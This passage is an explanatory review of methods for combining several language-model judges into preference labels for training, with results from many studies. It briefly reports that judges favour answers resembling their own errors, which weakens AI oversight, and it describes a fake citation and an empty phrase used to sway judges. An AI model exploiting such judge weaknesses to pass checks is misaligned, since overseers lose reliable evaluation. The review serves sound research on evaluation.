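AGORA, Ahn's method, starts from ratings, such as scores from 1 to 5. It borrows from item response theory, the statistics behind many standardized tests, which estimates students' abilities and the properties of the questions at the same time. In AGORA, responses take the place of students and judges take the place of questions. The probability that judge $i$ gives a response of quality $\theta$ a rating of at least $k$ is

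$$P(\text{rating} \ge k) = \sigma(\alpha_i\theta - \beta_{ik})$$

The parameter $\alpha_i$ is judge $i$'s reliability, or how strongly its ratings respond to quality. The thresholds $\beta_{ik}$ describe how the judge uses the rating scale, so a 4 from a harsh judge can raise the estimated quality more than a 4 from a lenient one. AGORA alternates between estimating the qualities and updating the judges' parameters. A judge's weight is roughly proportional to $\alpha_i^2$, so halving its reliability cuts its weight to about a quarter.

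When judges rate several qualities, AGORA estimates each judge's reliability separately for each quality. It also learns how the qualities are related, so a summary's coherence ratings can help estimate its relevance.

Ahn drew 100 random panels of five judges from ten models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The table shows the average correlation with human ratings on the full datasets. WMT22 contains translations from English into German.

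| Method | SummEval | Topical-Chat | WMT22 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 0.543 | 0.703 | 0.434 |
| Average without the judge that agrees least with the others | 0.562 | 0.710 | 0.437 |
| Dawid-Skene | 0.561 | 0.717 | 0.438 |
| AGORA | 0.568 | 0.729 | 0.439 |

AGORA's advantage over a plain average is small but reliable. On SummEval and Topical-Chat, it beat the average for at least 96% of the panels. Dropping the judge that agrees least with the others, which takes a few lines of code, achieved about three-quarters of the gain on SummEval but only about a quarter on Topical-Chat.

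Dawid-Skene, a method from 1979, estimates how often each judge gives each rating at each true level of quality. On a five-point scale, it must estimate 20 numbers per judge. AGORA needs only five because it takes into account that 4 lies between 3 and 5. The difference matters most with little data. With 50 SummEval summaries, AGORA reached 0.545, the plain average 0.518 and Dawid-Skene 0.514.

Ahn also analyzes when it helps to estimate the judges' reliability. If all the judges are equally reliable, equal weights are already right, and estimating the weights can only add noise. The number of items needed to beat a plain average is inversely proportional to the square of the spread in reliability, so doubling the spread cuts the number of items to a quarter. This fits the film experiment, in which weighting helped only when the panel included bad sources.

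Ratings can't form loops, and rating ten responses takes ten judgments per judge, while comparing them takes 90. But ratings may contain less information. In Hu and colleagues' test of choosing among ten responses, a majority vote based on ratings from 1 to 5 averaged 52.70, a point below a majority vote based on comparisons. Ahn also tested a version of AGORA for comparisons, and it did slightly better than a model like BT-sigma. But he derived those comparisons from the judges' ratings, so his results don't show whether it is better to ask judges for ratings or comparisons.

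### Picking correct answers

Weak supervision has worked best with judges when the task was to find a correct answer. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (Saad-Falcon, Buchanan et al., 2025) describes a system called Weaver. Llama 3.3 70B wrote 100 responses to each question, and 33 reward models and language-model judges scored them. Weaver turned the scores into yes-or-no votes on whether each response was correct, discarded the least useful voters, and estimated how reliable the others were.

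The estimates come from agreement, as in the triplet identity, but Weaver gives each judge two accuracy parameters. Let $a_i$ be the share of correct responses that judge $i$ approves, $b_i$ the share of wrong ones it approves, and $\pi$ the share of all responses that are correct. If the judges err independently, judges $i$ and $j$ both approve a response with probability

$$\pi a_i a_j + (1-\pi) b_i b_j$$

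Weaver searches for values of $a$ and $b$ that match the approval rates of every judge and every pair of judges. Having two parameters is useful because many judges approve wrong answers too readily. If a judge approves 80% of correct responses and 40% of wrong ones, its approval only doubles the odds that a response is correct, while its rejection divides them by three. Weaver estimates $\pi$ from labels on 1% of the data, or about five to ten questions.

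On four benchmarks of mathematics, science and general knowledge, the first response was correct 68.4% of the time on average. Choosing the most common final answer among the 100 responses raised this to 72.2%, and Weaver reached 87.7%. A perfect selector would have reached 91.9%, because for some questions none of the responses was correct. Weaver also beat plain averages of the same judges by 2.4 to 10.1 percentage points, so weighting the judges improved accuracy.

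The team also tried fitting separate models to questions of similar difficulty, which they measured by the share of correct responses. A developer without the answers couldn't measure difficulty this way, so they wouldn't get any gain from this step. Each added judge helped less, partly because the judges made the same mistakes on hard questions.

Running 33 judges on 100 responses takes a lot of computation, so the team trained a model with 400 million parameters to predict Weaver's combined verdicts. It kept about 98% of Weaver's performance and reduced the computation needed for checking by more than 99.9%. This small model serves the same purpose as a reward model trained on combined rankings, but the paper mentions RLHF only as future work.

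### Why preferences are harder

Correctness is an easier target than preference because it usually has two possible values, and a few questions with known answers are enough to estimate how common each is. People also agree on the answer to an arithmetic problem far more often than on which of two responses is better.

Weaver only has to find one correct response, so if 40 of the 100 responses are correct, their order relative to each other doesn't matter. Preference data often requires a choice between two acceptable responses, which is where judges are least reliable. Correct answers to the same problem also tend to match, which is why choosing the most common one helps, but there is no reason to expect two good poems to match.

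*LLMs Judge Themselves* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) offers some evidence of this difference. Three versions of GPT-4o and three Claude models answered the same questions, and each model then ranked all six anonymous responses, including its own. The team merged these rankings in several ways and compared the results with Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between the responses of two models.

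The Kemeny rule, which the paper calls Kemeny-Young, mostly did best. On the team's general set of questions, its rankings had an average correlation of 0.367 with the human ranking of the models, against 0.300 for averaging the ranks and 0.313 for the best single judge. It also put about 68% of pairs in the human order, against about 65% for the best single judge. Another voting rule put slightly more pairs in the human order, so the evidence for merging the rankings is clearer than the evidence for the Kemeny rule in particular.

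Merging also reduced the effect of self-preference. Claude 3.5 Haiku gave its own responses an average rank of 3.0, while the other five models gave them 3.9. Under the Kemeny rule, Haiku's responses had an average rank of 3.98 with its own vote and 4.02 without it. One biased vote in six has little effect, but a bias shared by several judges would have much more.

Agreement for single questions was strongest and most stable on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and weaker and more variable on creative writing. However, averaging the rankings over all the creative-writing questions raised the correlation with the human ranking to 0.914. Averaging over many questions can therefore put six models in nearly the right order even when the rankings for single questions are poor.

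Preference data must order the responses to each prompt correctly, so the lower figures for single questions are more relevant. They are still an imperfect test, because Chatbot Arena ranks models by their overall performance. If the weakest model writes the best poem, a judge that correctly ranks the poem first loses points for disagreeing with the leaderboard.

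## What happens when the judges share the same mistakes?

Suppose that three language-model judges each choose the longer of two responses 95% of the time, whatever the responses contain, and that annotators prefer the longer response only 60% of the time. Each judge's votes then have a correlation of 0.9 with length, and length has a correlation of 0.2 with the annotators' choices. Suppose also that the judges' occasional departures from length are independent of each other and of which response is better. Any two judges have an agreement of 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, and for each of them the triplet identity gives

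$$c^2 = \frac{0.81 \times 0.81}{0.81} = 0.81$$

That means a correlation of 0.9 with the truth, or 95% accuracy. The judges' actual correlation with the annotators' choices is 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18, so they agree with the annotators on 59% of pairs.

Collecting more unlabeled prompts would not correct the estimate, because three judges who really were 95% accurate and made independent mistakes would agree exactly as often. About a hundred pairs labeled by annotators would be enough to tell 59% accuracy from 95%. The confidence of the combined ranking is even further off. When all three judges agree, a label model that assumes independence calculates the odds in favor of their choice as 19³, or nearly 7,000 to 1, while the real odds are 3 to 2.

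Adding a good judge doesn't make this panel more accurate. Suppose a fourth judge is right on 80% of pairs and its errors are unrelated to length. Every triplet that includes it also includes two length judges, so it appears to be only 56% accurate. Its log-odds weight is 0.24, against 2.94 for each of the others, so its vote never changes the result. The combined ranking stays about 60% accurate, below the 80% that the fourth judge would achieve alone.

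### How often models make the same mistakes

Real judges are less extreme, but their mistakes still overlap. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models' answers to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Each question had three wrong answers, so choosing among them at random would give 33%. Among 349 models on another leaderboard, where most questions had ten options, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% for random choice.

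Some of this overlap comes from the questions, since most models and most people are likely to pick a plausible wrong answer. A panel will still return that answer. More accurate models also shared more of their errors. In the set of 71 models, a one-standard-deviation increase in one model's accuracy was associated with a 5.5-point rise in matching wrong answers, while two models being from the same company was associated with a rise of only 2.2 points.

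Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found a similar trend with a different measure. Two models that are each right 90% of the time will agree often even if their mistakes are unrelated, so the team subtracted the agreement expected from accuracy alone:

$$\kappa = \frac{\text{observed agreement} - \text{expected agreement}}{1 - \text{expected agreement}}$$

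A value of 0 means that two models agree no more than unrelated models of the same accuracy would. Across 130 models, $\kappa$ rose with capability, even between models from different developers.

Goel and colleagues had nine judges mark answers from 39 models without seeing the correct answers. The judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, with correlations of 0.35 to 0.65 after the team controlled for accuracy. For instance, Qwen 2.5 72B accepted 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen 2.5 7B but only 67% of those from Llama 3.1 70B, even though the Llama model was more accurate on multiple-choice versions of the questions, at 51% against 41%.

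### What a panel of nine is worth

The most direct measurement of whole panels comes from Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*. Nine models from seven developers, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, judged 1,000 pairs of responses from RewardBench. They also answered questions about how two short texts relate, such as whether one contradicts the other, from three datasets with 100 human labels per question. If $\bar\phi$ is the average correlation between two judges' errors, then $k$ judges are worth

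$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\bar\phi}$$

independent votes. The three length judges above have $\bar\phi$ of about 0.80, so together they are worth 1.15 votes. On RewardBench the real judges had $\bar\phi = 0.44$, which makes nine of them worth 1.99. More judges with the same overlap could never be worth more than 1/0.44, or about 2.3.

The panel's majority vote was right on 92.7% of the RewardBench pairs, below the best single judge's 95.5%. A majority vote of independent judges with the same individual accuracy would have been right on 99.5%. On the main text-comparison dataset, the panel was wrong on 9.1% of the questions where all nine judges agreed, compared with about 0.02% expected if their errors were independent. Differences in question difficulty, measured by how much the human labelers disagreed, explained at most about a third of the shortfall relative to independent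 judges on the three text-comparison datasets.

Choosing judges from different developers helped little. The three pairs with the most similar errors each combined judges from different developers, and Claude and Gemini had the highest correlation, at 0.60. Asking the judges to reason step by step made their errors more alike. People's errors overlap too, but Kohli estimates that a panel of ten annotators would be equivalent to four to six independent votes on the same questions.

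The "correct" answer in these datasets is the one most annotators chose, so some of the judges' shared errors may be reasonable readings that most annotators didn't choose. These errors are still a problem for a developer who wants preference data that reproduces annotators' choices, because they may reflect consistent tastes of the panel's own.

Estimating the judges' reliability didn't fix the problem. Dawid-Skene, which estimates it without labels, scored 70.7% on the main text-comparison dataset, below the 72.0% of a plain majority vote, and only matched the majority on RewardBench. Weights based on the judges' measured accuracy hardly helped. Kohli concludes that methods designed for shared errors face the same limit, but did not test any confounder-aware methods. The formula for $n_{\text{eff}}$ describes a panel with equal votes, which better weights can sometimes outperform. In the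 panel with three length judges and one good judge, ignoring the length judges would raise accuracy from about 60% to 80%.

A panel can still be useful when its effective number of votes is small. In *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of product labels for online shops, 21 combinations of judge models and prompts were equivalent to about 2.6 independent votes, yet the panel outperformed every individual judge. The judges' errors had a correlation of 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 between families, so a new family added more than a new prompt.

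### Separating quality from shared habits

If the example panel gains a second good judge, also 80% accurate, two judges track quality and three track length. The triplets now give conflicting estimates of accuracy. A good judge appears to be 80% accurate when grouped with the other good judge and a length judge, but 56% accurate when grouped with two length judges. These rates of agreement can be produced by two hidden quantities but not by one, so a statistical method can use the conflict as evidence of a second hidden quantity.

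*CARE*, from a Wisconsin-Madison team that includes Changho Shin, looks for confounders. These are features, such as length or style, that sway several judges but aren't the quality being judged. The method starts from the judges' scores and has four steps.

First, it measures how each pair of judges' scores vary together when the other judges' scores stay fixed. The resulting table, $\hat\Theta$, is the inverse of the scores' covariance matrix.

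Second, it splits this table into two parts, $S - L$. The part $S$ holds direct links between particular judges, such as two models built on the same base, and the method expects few of them. The part $L$ holds the effects of hidden factors that influence many judges at once. Each factor has one number per judge, called a loading, and its effect on a pair of judges is proportional to the product of their loadings. With 14 judges and two factors, 28 loadings must account for 91 pairs, so a factor can't easily imitate an isolated link between two judges. The method finds the split by minimizing

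$$\tfrac{1}{2}\lVert \hat\Theta - (S - L)\rVert^2 + \gamma\big(\lVert S\rVert_1 + \tau\lVert L\rVert_*\big)$$

The first term measures the misfit, $\lVert S\rVert_1$ penalizes direct links, and $\lVert L\rVert_*$ penalizes hidden factors. The settings $\gamma$ and $\tau$ control the strength of these penalties.

Third, the method separates the factors from each other. Pairwise data alone can't do this, because "quality plus length" and "quality minus length" explain the same table just as well as "quality" and "length" do. CARE-SVD, the variant for numerical scores, separates them by assuming that the factors' loadings are unrelated across judges and that the factors differ in strength. The first assumption fails if, for example, the judges that are best at recognizing quality also score long answers higher.

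CARE-Tensor, the variant for two-way choices, uses more information. It divides the judges into three groups with no direct links between them and averages the products of scores from all three groups. It then splits these averages into four components using tensor decomposition, which Vishwakarma and colleagues used for rankings. Each component describes how the judges tend to score for one combination of quality (high or low) and confounder (present or absent).

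Finally, the method has to identify which factor is quality. By default it uses the strongest one, assuming that quality should influence more judges, and more strongly, than any confounder. CARE-Tensor relies on the same assumption to identify which of its four components represent high quality.

### When the strongest factor is the wrong one

In the panel with two good judges and three length judges, length is the strongest factor. CARE's default would therefore separate the two factors behind the judges' scores but select length, the wrong factor, because the scores alone don't identify which one annotators care about.

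Instead of assuming that the strongest factor is the right one, one can choose the factor that agrees best with a small set of human ratings. In the example, the good judges are right on 80% of pairs and judging by length is right on 60%, so about 50 labeled pairs would nearly always identify the right factor, far fewer than are needed to train a reward model. The paper also suggests preferring a factor that influences many judges about equally, but this fails when most judges share the bias.

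The default did work on real ratings. On all four datasets where the method found more than one usable factor, the strongest factor gave the lowest error. In another test, the team added two crude programs to a panel of ten language models and two people rating answers to questions. One program's scores tracked answer length. CARE-SVD put that program on a separate factor with a loading of 0.74, while the two people had loadings below 0.1 on it. A small Gemma model also loaded heavily on that factor (0.60), which suggests that it favored longer answers too.

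Both people had loadings of 0.34 on the "quality" factor, while four of the language models had loadings between 0.66 and 0.80. The factor therefore represents what those models have in common better than what the people have in common. It may still be a decent measure of quality, since people's ratings are noisy, but the standard that a panel of language models agrees on most isn't necessarily a human one.

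In simulations where most scores depended on a confounder, the accuracy of CARE-SVD, the default method, fell toward chance as the confounder grew stronger. CARE-Tensor stayed accurate, but the researchers had given it the correct grouping of judges and a small labeled set for identifying quality.

### Results on preference pairs

*CARE* uses 12 datasets, five of which contain preferences between two texts. Between 11 and 20 small language models (0.6 to 14 billion parameters) scored each pair from −3 to 3 according to which text they preferred and by how much. The table gives the percentage of pairs on which each combined verdict matched the dataset's label. The label marks the better response overall in PKU-BETTER and the safer response in PKU-SAFER. SHP is a Stanford preference dataset.

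| Method | Chatbot Arena | PKU-BETTER | PKU-SAFER | SHP | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 51.7 | 70.1 | 69.8 | 62.6 | 60.0 |
| Plain average of scores | 55.1 | 72.6 | 71.7 | 63.4 | 68.3 |
| Shin and colleagues' earlier method | 50.7 | 70.3 | 70.1 | 62.9 | 71.3 |
| Dawid-Skene | 54.6 | 55.1 | 54.8 | 61.2 | 70.5 |
| GLAD | 51.0 | 69.7 | 67.1 | 64.4 | 71.8 |
| MACE | 55.0 | 73.4 | 73.5 | 58.0 | 70.6 |
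| CARE-SVD | 58.0 | 69.1 | 69.0 | 54.3 | 69.5 |
| CARE-Tensor | 56.4 | 77.9 | 73.1 | 69.5 | 81.4 |

The version of Shin's earlier method included here is the one for numerical scores. GLAD and MACE come from research on crowd workers. GLAD allows for some items being harder than others, and MACE is designed to detect workers who answer carelessly.

CARE-Tensor beat the majority vote on all five datasets and every older method on four of them. Its lead of nearly 10 points on the summaries is the best evidence that modeling a shared confounder can improve preference labels. CARE-SVD was much less dependable. It had the highest score on Chatbot Arena but did worse than the majority vote on both PKU datasets and on SHP, where it was barely better than guessing.

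On the PKU datasets, Dawid-Skene scored 15 points below a majority vote of the same judges, a result that resembles the length example. The method finds the hidden two-way split that best explains the votes, so if a shared habit explains them better than quality does, it will learn the habit. The paper doesn't establish that this happened. On PKU-SAFER, the confounder that CARE-Tensor found had a correlation of only 0.12 with length, so if a shared habit was responsible, it was probably something other than length.

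The results on Chatbot Arena are less encouraging. CARE-SVD scored 58.0% and the earlier method 50.7%, where guessing would score 50%. Part of the improvement over a majority vote comes from using the size of the judges' scores, since a plain average of those scores already reaches 55.1%. The small judges may have been too poor at predicting which responses people would prefer, and a method that removes a shared bias still needs some judges whose scores track quality.

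The benchmark also used more human labels than the method's description suggests. The team set aside 15% of each dataset and chose the penalty settings that performed best on those labels. For Chatbot Arena, that is 750 labeled pairs, enough to measure each judge's accuracy to within about 2 points and pick the most accurate one. The comparison doesn't include the best single judge, which usually beat the panel in Kohli's experiments.

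All of these tests used scores for pairs of texts, so they don't show how well CARE would combine rankings of three or more responses.

CARE-SVD had the lowest error on all six datasets with numerical ratings. The paper's headline figure, a 26.8% reduction in error, is relative to a majority vote on UltraFeedback. The reduction on that dataset was 9% relative to a plain average, which is the more natural way to combine ratings.

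The methods were also tested on deliberate attempts to sway the judges. Adding a fake citation to a response changed CARE's combined score by 0.23 points on a ten-point scale, compared with 0.33 for a plain average. In another test, the response was only an empty phrase. A majority of the judges accepted "Thought process:" as a correct answer 67% of the time, while CARE-Tensor never did. But every response in that test was wrong, so a method that rejected everything would have scored the same.

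### Why more judges may not help

Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, describe the links between judges directly instead of looking for hidden factors. An Ising model is a tool from physics for magnets, in which neighboring atoms tend to line up. Here the judges take the place of atoms. If $v_j$ is 1 when judge $j$ votes yes and 0 when it votes no, the probability of a set of votes when the right answer is $y$ is proportional to

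$$\exp\Big(\sum_{j} a_j(y)\, v_j + \sum_{\text{pairs } j,k} b_{jk}(y)\, v_j v_k\Big)$$

The number $a_j(y)$ measures how readily judge $j$ votes yes, and $b_{jk}(y)$ measures the link between judges $j$ and $k$. A positive link makes it more likely that both vote yes. If every link is zero, the judges are conditionally independent, and the best rule is the usual weighted vote. If the links are the same for both answers, the best rule is still a weighted vote, but its weights account for judges who repeat each other. If the links depend on the answer, the best rule also depends on which judges voted yes together.

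The paper proves that a rule that assumes judges err independently can keep making errors no matter how many judges are added. For example, suppose judges vote on whether responses are acceptable, and half of the responses are. For an unacceptable response, 40% of the judges vote yes. For an acceptable one, the judges' votes are correlated, with 90% voting yes four times out of five and only 10% voting yes the rest of the time.

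Each judge is better than chance, approving 74% of acceptable responses and 40% of unacceptable ones. A rule that assumes independence treats a 10% approval rate as overwhelming evidence against a response. It therefore rejects the fifth of acceptable responses that get only 10% approval, for an overall error rate of 10%. Adding a thousand judges would only make the evidence against these responses look stronger. A rule based on how the panel actually behaves would accept them, because unacceptable responses get about 40% approval.

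A real panel would probably not reject good responses more firmly than bad ones. The theorem shows that this failure is possible, but experiments are needed to measure how large the problem is in practice. The paper's worked example is similarly contrived, because two of its three judges usually vote the wrong way. For one set of votes in that example, the independence rule assigns the wrong answer a probability of 97%, when the correct figure is 4%.

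Balasubramanian and colleagues used six judges in their experiments, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, DeepSeek-R1 and two Llama 4 models. The judges decided whether a passage answers a question, whether a comment is toxic, and whether a summary is good. The table gives the share of items that each rule classified correctly.

| Task | Equal votes | Weighted votes, assuming independence | Ising model, same links for both answers | Ising model, links depend on the answer |
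|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| Toxicity | 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.79 |
| Summaries | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.64 | 0.68 |

The gains over weighted voting are 7 or 8 points on every task, much larger than the gains of weighted voting over equal votes. They suggest that Kohli's pessimism about better ways to combine votes is too general, although Kohli's tasks and judges were different. The models learned from votes without labels, but the team adjusted their settings by hand for the best performance, an advantage that a developer without labels wouldn't have.

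Preference pairs would probably benefit less. If the labels A and B are assigned at random, swapping them reverses every vote and the right answer, but judges who agreed still agree. The links between judges therefore can't depend on which response is better, so the most flexible version of the model has no advantage. The simpler version still beat weighted voting by 3 to 6 points on the three tasks, and it could help with pairs when some judges repeat each other more than others.

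Shuffling also makes it impossible to recognize a good response by an unusually large majority against it. If equally good judges all favor the wrong response on the same fifth of pairs, their votes on those pairs look just like their votes on the pairs they get right, so no rule that uses only the votes can correct the errors.

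## How is a model trained on weak preferences, and does it match one trained on human ones?

RLHF and DPO usually train on pairs of responses, but a label model returns a whole ranking and probabilities that indicate which parts are uncertain. A developer can split the ranking into pairs, train on the whole ranking, or use the probabilities in training.

### Pairs, whole orders and soft labels

Splitting a ranking into pairs is the simplest option, but it gives all six pairs from the leap-year ranking A, B, D, C equal weight, even if the label model assigned a probability near 1 to A beating C and had little evidence on whether A beats B.

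The usual way to train on a whole order is the Plackett-Luce model, named after the statistician Robin Plackett and the psychologist Duncan Luce. Like the loss that trained the film-scoring network, it treats a ranking as a series of choices from the best response down. If $y_1$ is the top response and $y_K$ the bottom one, the probability of the order is

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \succ \dots \succ y_K \mid x) = \prod_{i=1}^{K-1} \frac{e^{r(x,y_i)}}{\sum_{j=i}^{K} e^{r(x,y_j)}}$$

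Suppose a reward model scores three responses 2, 1 and 0. The first response is ranked first with probability $e^2/(e^2+e+1) = 0.665$, and the second is then ranked above the third with probability $e/(e+1) = 0.731$. The product, about 0.49, is the probability of this order, and the probabilities of the other five orders add up to about 0.51. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded orders more likely. Replacing the reward with DPO's $s(x,y)$ gives a version of DPO for rankings.

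The two approaches give nearly the same loss when a ranking matches the model's own order. The order in the example has a Plackett-Luce loss of 0.72, and its three pairs have a total loss of 0.75. For the reverse order, the losses are 3.72 and 4.75, so a badly wrong ranking adds somewhat more to the loss when it is split into pairs.

Both approaches ignore the label model's uncertainty. In the earlier example, where a judge narrowly outvoted a length rule and a readability formula, A beat B with a probability of only 0.67. The same calculation gives 0.97 for A over C and 0.99 for B over C. One can use these numbers as soft labels. If $\Delta$ is the gap between the two scores and $q$ is the probability that the first response is better, the pairwise loss becomes

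$$-q\log\sigma(\Delta) - (1-q)\log\sigma(-\Delta)$$

With $q = 1$, this is the ordinary loss, which keeps falling as the gap widens. With $q = 0.67$, the loss is lowest at a gap of 0.71, where the model gives A a 67% chance of winning. If the gap is larger than that, training reduces it.

Another option, used in *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger*, is to keep the hard label but multiply the pair's loss by $2(q - 0.5)$. This weight runs from 0 for a coin flip to 1 for certainty, so a label of 0.67 gets a weight of 0.34. The table shows how strongly each version pushes the gap at three points in training. A positive number means the push widens the gap.

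| Gap between A and B | Label of 1 | Soft label of 0.67 | Label of 1, weight of 0.34 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| 0.71 | 0.33 | 0 | 0.11 |
| 2 | 0.12 | −0.21 | 0.04 |

DPO starts with a reward gap of zero for every pair of responses, so a soft label and a weight have the same effect at first. Later, the soft label stops the model from becoming more certain than the label model, while the weight only slows the increase in its certainty.

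Both versions depend on accurate probabilities, and the ones Hauptvogel's team got from simple rules were far too high. A soft label of 0.90 sets a target gap of 2.2, but the labels in one of the team's runs were only 53% accurate, and a soft label of 0.53 would set a target of 0.12. A developer could detect an error of that size by having annotators label a few hundred pairs, then correct the probabilities before training.

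### Do whole rankings beat pairs?

*Beyond Pairwise* (Tang and Feng, 2025) describes a general method called ranked choice preference optimization (RCPO). It takes any suitable statistical model of how people choose from a list, replaces that model's measure of quality with DPO's $s(x,y)$, and trains the language model to make the recorded choices likely. Plackett-Luce is one such statistical model. Another is a relative of the Mallows model used to combine sources, but here it describes how a single recorded ranking deviates from the order implied by the language model's scores.

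Their Mallows model replaces the Kendall tau distance with one that makes the probabilities easy to compute. It compares only neighbors in the recorded ranking, and an error near the top costs more. With four responses, having the top two in the wrong order adds 3 to the distance, the middle two 2, and the bottom two 1. To make training possible, the team also smooths the loss. For a single pair it becomes

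$$w(x)\,\sigma\big(s(x,y_l) - s(x,y_w)\big)$$

where $w(x)$ is larger for prompts on which the language model's own text is more predictable, as a stand-in for how much preferences vary.

Under DPO, the push rises from 0.50 when the scores are equal to 0.88 when the rejected response leads by 2. Under the Mallows loss, leaving out $w(x)$, it falls from 0.25 to 0.10 over the same range, so a label that strongly contradicts the model has little effect. This protects the model from bad labels but also slows the correction of its worst errors.

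For the experiments, Tang and Feng generated several responses to each UltraFeedback prompt and ranked them by the scores of one reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2. The table shows results for Llama 3 8B. AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard give the percentage of prompts on which the trained model beat an older version of GPT-4, and the last column gives wins over the preferred responses in UltraFeedback's test set. GPT-4.1 mini judged all the comparisons.

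| Training data and loss | AlpacaEval | AlpacaEval, corrected for length | Arena-Hard | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (the starting model) | 24.4 | 24.8 | 23.6 | 42.5 |
| One pair per prompt, DPO | 40.2 | 41.2 | 32.6 | 62.4 |
| All pairs implied by the top two of five, DPO | 38.5 | 33.0 | 29.6 | 52.0 |
| Top two of five, Plackett-Luce | 47.7 | 40.1 | 35.8 | 64.0 |
| One pair per prompt, Mallows | 48.7 | 39.3 | 36.5 | 66.3 |
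| Top two of five, Mallows | 53.0 | 42.0 | 37.2 | 68.9 |
| Full order of five, Mallows | 51.1 | 39.9 | 37.4 | – |

Training on the top-two rankings with a Plackett-Luce loss beat splitting the same rankings into pairs by 6 to 12 points. But DPO on one pair per prompt also beat the split, so the split may have done worse because the model overfit to seven overlapping pairs per prompt, as InstructGPT's reward model did when its pairs were shuffled into one dataset.

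With one pair of responses per prompt, changing the loss from DPO to Mallows added 8.5 points on AlpacaEval and 3.9 on UltraFeedback. Keeping the Mallows loss but training on the top two of five responses instead of one pair added a further 4.3 and 2.6 points. Ranking all five did no better than identifying the top two, perhaps because the order of the weaker responses is harder to get right.

Correcting for response length removes much of the gain. On AlpacaEval, the best Mallows model leads DPO by 12.8 points before the correction and by 0.7 after it. The corrected results for other models are mixed, with the Mallows version 6 points ahead of DPO on Mistral 7B and 2 points behind on Gemma 2 9B.

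*Divergence based Ranked Preference Alignment for LLMs* (Haldar, Xing and Song, 2026) instead treats each ranking as a source of good and bad examples, with high-ranked responses serving mostly as good ones, and trains the language model to tell the two groups apart. The choice of $f$-divergence, which measures how different the groups are, determines the exact loss. With total variation, each response's $\sigma(s(x,y))$ gets a fixed weight. For the leap-year ranking, the weights are +0.50 for A, +0.25 for B, −0.11 for D and −0.64 for C, apart from a common factor. Training therefore raises A and B, lowers D slightly, and lowers C most.

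Their comparison of pairs and rankings is better controlled because both got the same number of training steps. They ranked a fixed set of responses by how likely the trained model was to write each one, then measured the correlation with the reward model's ranking. For a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters, the correlation started at 0.031. DPO on pairs raised it to 0.100, and the Plackett-Luce version of DPO raised it to 0.113. On two other models, Plackett-Luce beat pairs by only 0.005. The team's own loss functions produced larger gains, reaching 0.149 and 0.165 on the small Qwen model.

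Models trained with the new losses also wrote better than those trained with Plackett-Luce, according to GPT-4.1 mini. Across four models, the versions trained with the total-variation loss beat the untrained ones on 55% to 95% of AlpacaEval's prompts, compared with 49% to 69% for Plackett-Luce. The test didn't include DPO on pairs.

Both studies suggest that using the whole order brings a modest benefit and that the shape of the loss matters more. Their methods apply directly to the last step, training on a combined ranking, because neither depends on who made the ranking. But the rankings in these studies came from a single reward model, and Haldar and colleagues kept only those in which neighboring responses had clearly different scores. A ranking combined from weak sources would contain many close calls, so a developer would probably do better to drop or down-weight them than to treat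 the whole order as equally certain.

### One small model in place of annotators

The closest comparisons between weak and human labels use only one weak source. In *Your Weak LLM Is Secretly a Strong Teacher for Alignment*, Tao and Li (2025) split about 100,000 response pairs from HH-RLHF in half. They trained OPT-125M, a language model with 125 million parameters, on the human labels in one half and used it to label the other. They then trained larger models on the second half, once with OPT-125M's labels and once with the human labels. Each time, they first trained the larger model to imitate the preferred responses, then trained it with DPO.

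A separate reward model scored the trained models' responses. The 1.3-billion-parameter OPT model averaged 4.84 when trained on weak labels and 4.63 when trained on human labels. Training on weak labels also led to higher scores for three larger OPT models, for Llama 2, Mistral and Gemma models with about 7 billion parameters, and on a second dataset of summaries of Reddit posts. GPT-4 compared the two versions of five models on 100 prompts and rated them about equal.

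There is stronger evidence that weak preferences work as well as human ones than that they work better. Over five other random divisions of the data, the two models averaged 4.81 and 4.67, with reported variances of 0.12 and 0.14. Taken literally, those variances mean that a typical run differed from the average by about 0.35, more than twice the gap between the models. No person judged the outputs. A model trained on GPT-4's labels also scored lower (4.52), which suggests that the measure is either too coarse to separate good labelers or biased toward the particular tastes in this dataset.

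The small model's labels matched the annotators' on only 60.6% of pairs, so Tao and Li ran several controls to find out why the labels still worked so well.

| Labels used to train OPT-1.3B | Match with annotators | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| None (the model before any fine-tuning) | – | 2.2 |
| Human, all pairs | 100% | 4.63 |
| OPT-125M, all pairs | 60.6% | 4.84 |
| Human, with random labels reversed | 60.6% | 3.91 |
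| Only pairs where OPT-125M agreed with annotators | 100% | 4.78 |
| OPT-125M, only pairs where it disagreed | 0% | 4.01 |
| Human, all reversed, on a random 39.4% of pairs | 0% | 1.53 |

Two sets of labels with the same agreement rate gave very different results, because random label reversals affected clear-cut pairs as often as close ones. The small model's labels mostly differed from the annotators' when the responses were similar in quality. Where the labels agreed, the reward model scored the preferred response higher by 2.27 on average. Where they differed, it scored the annotators' choice higher by only 0.36 on average, and it scored the small model's choice higher in 44.3% of cases. For a prompt asking which vegetables are healthiest, the annotator preferred "Most health benefits, or more specifically, most nutrients?" to an answer that listed kale, broccoli, cauliflower and cabbage.

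Errors on near-ties do little harm, even when they follow a pattern. In the tests of simple rules, consistent errors did more harm than random ones would have, but those rules erred on pairs with a clear answer, such as by preferring a long, evasive reply to a short, correct one. The agreement rate of a combined ranking is therefore a poor guide to how well it will train a model, unless one also knows which pairs it gets wrong.

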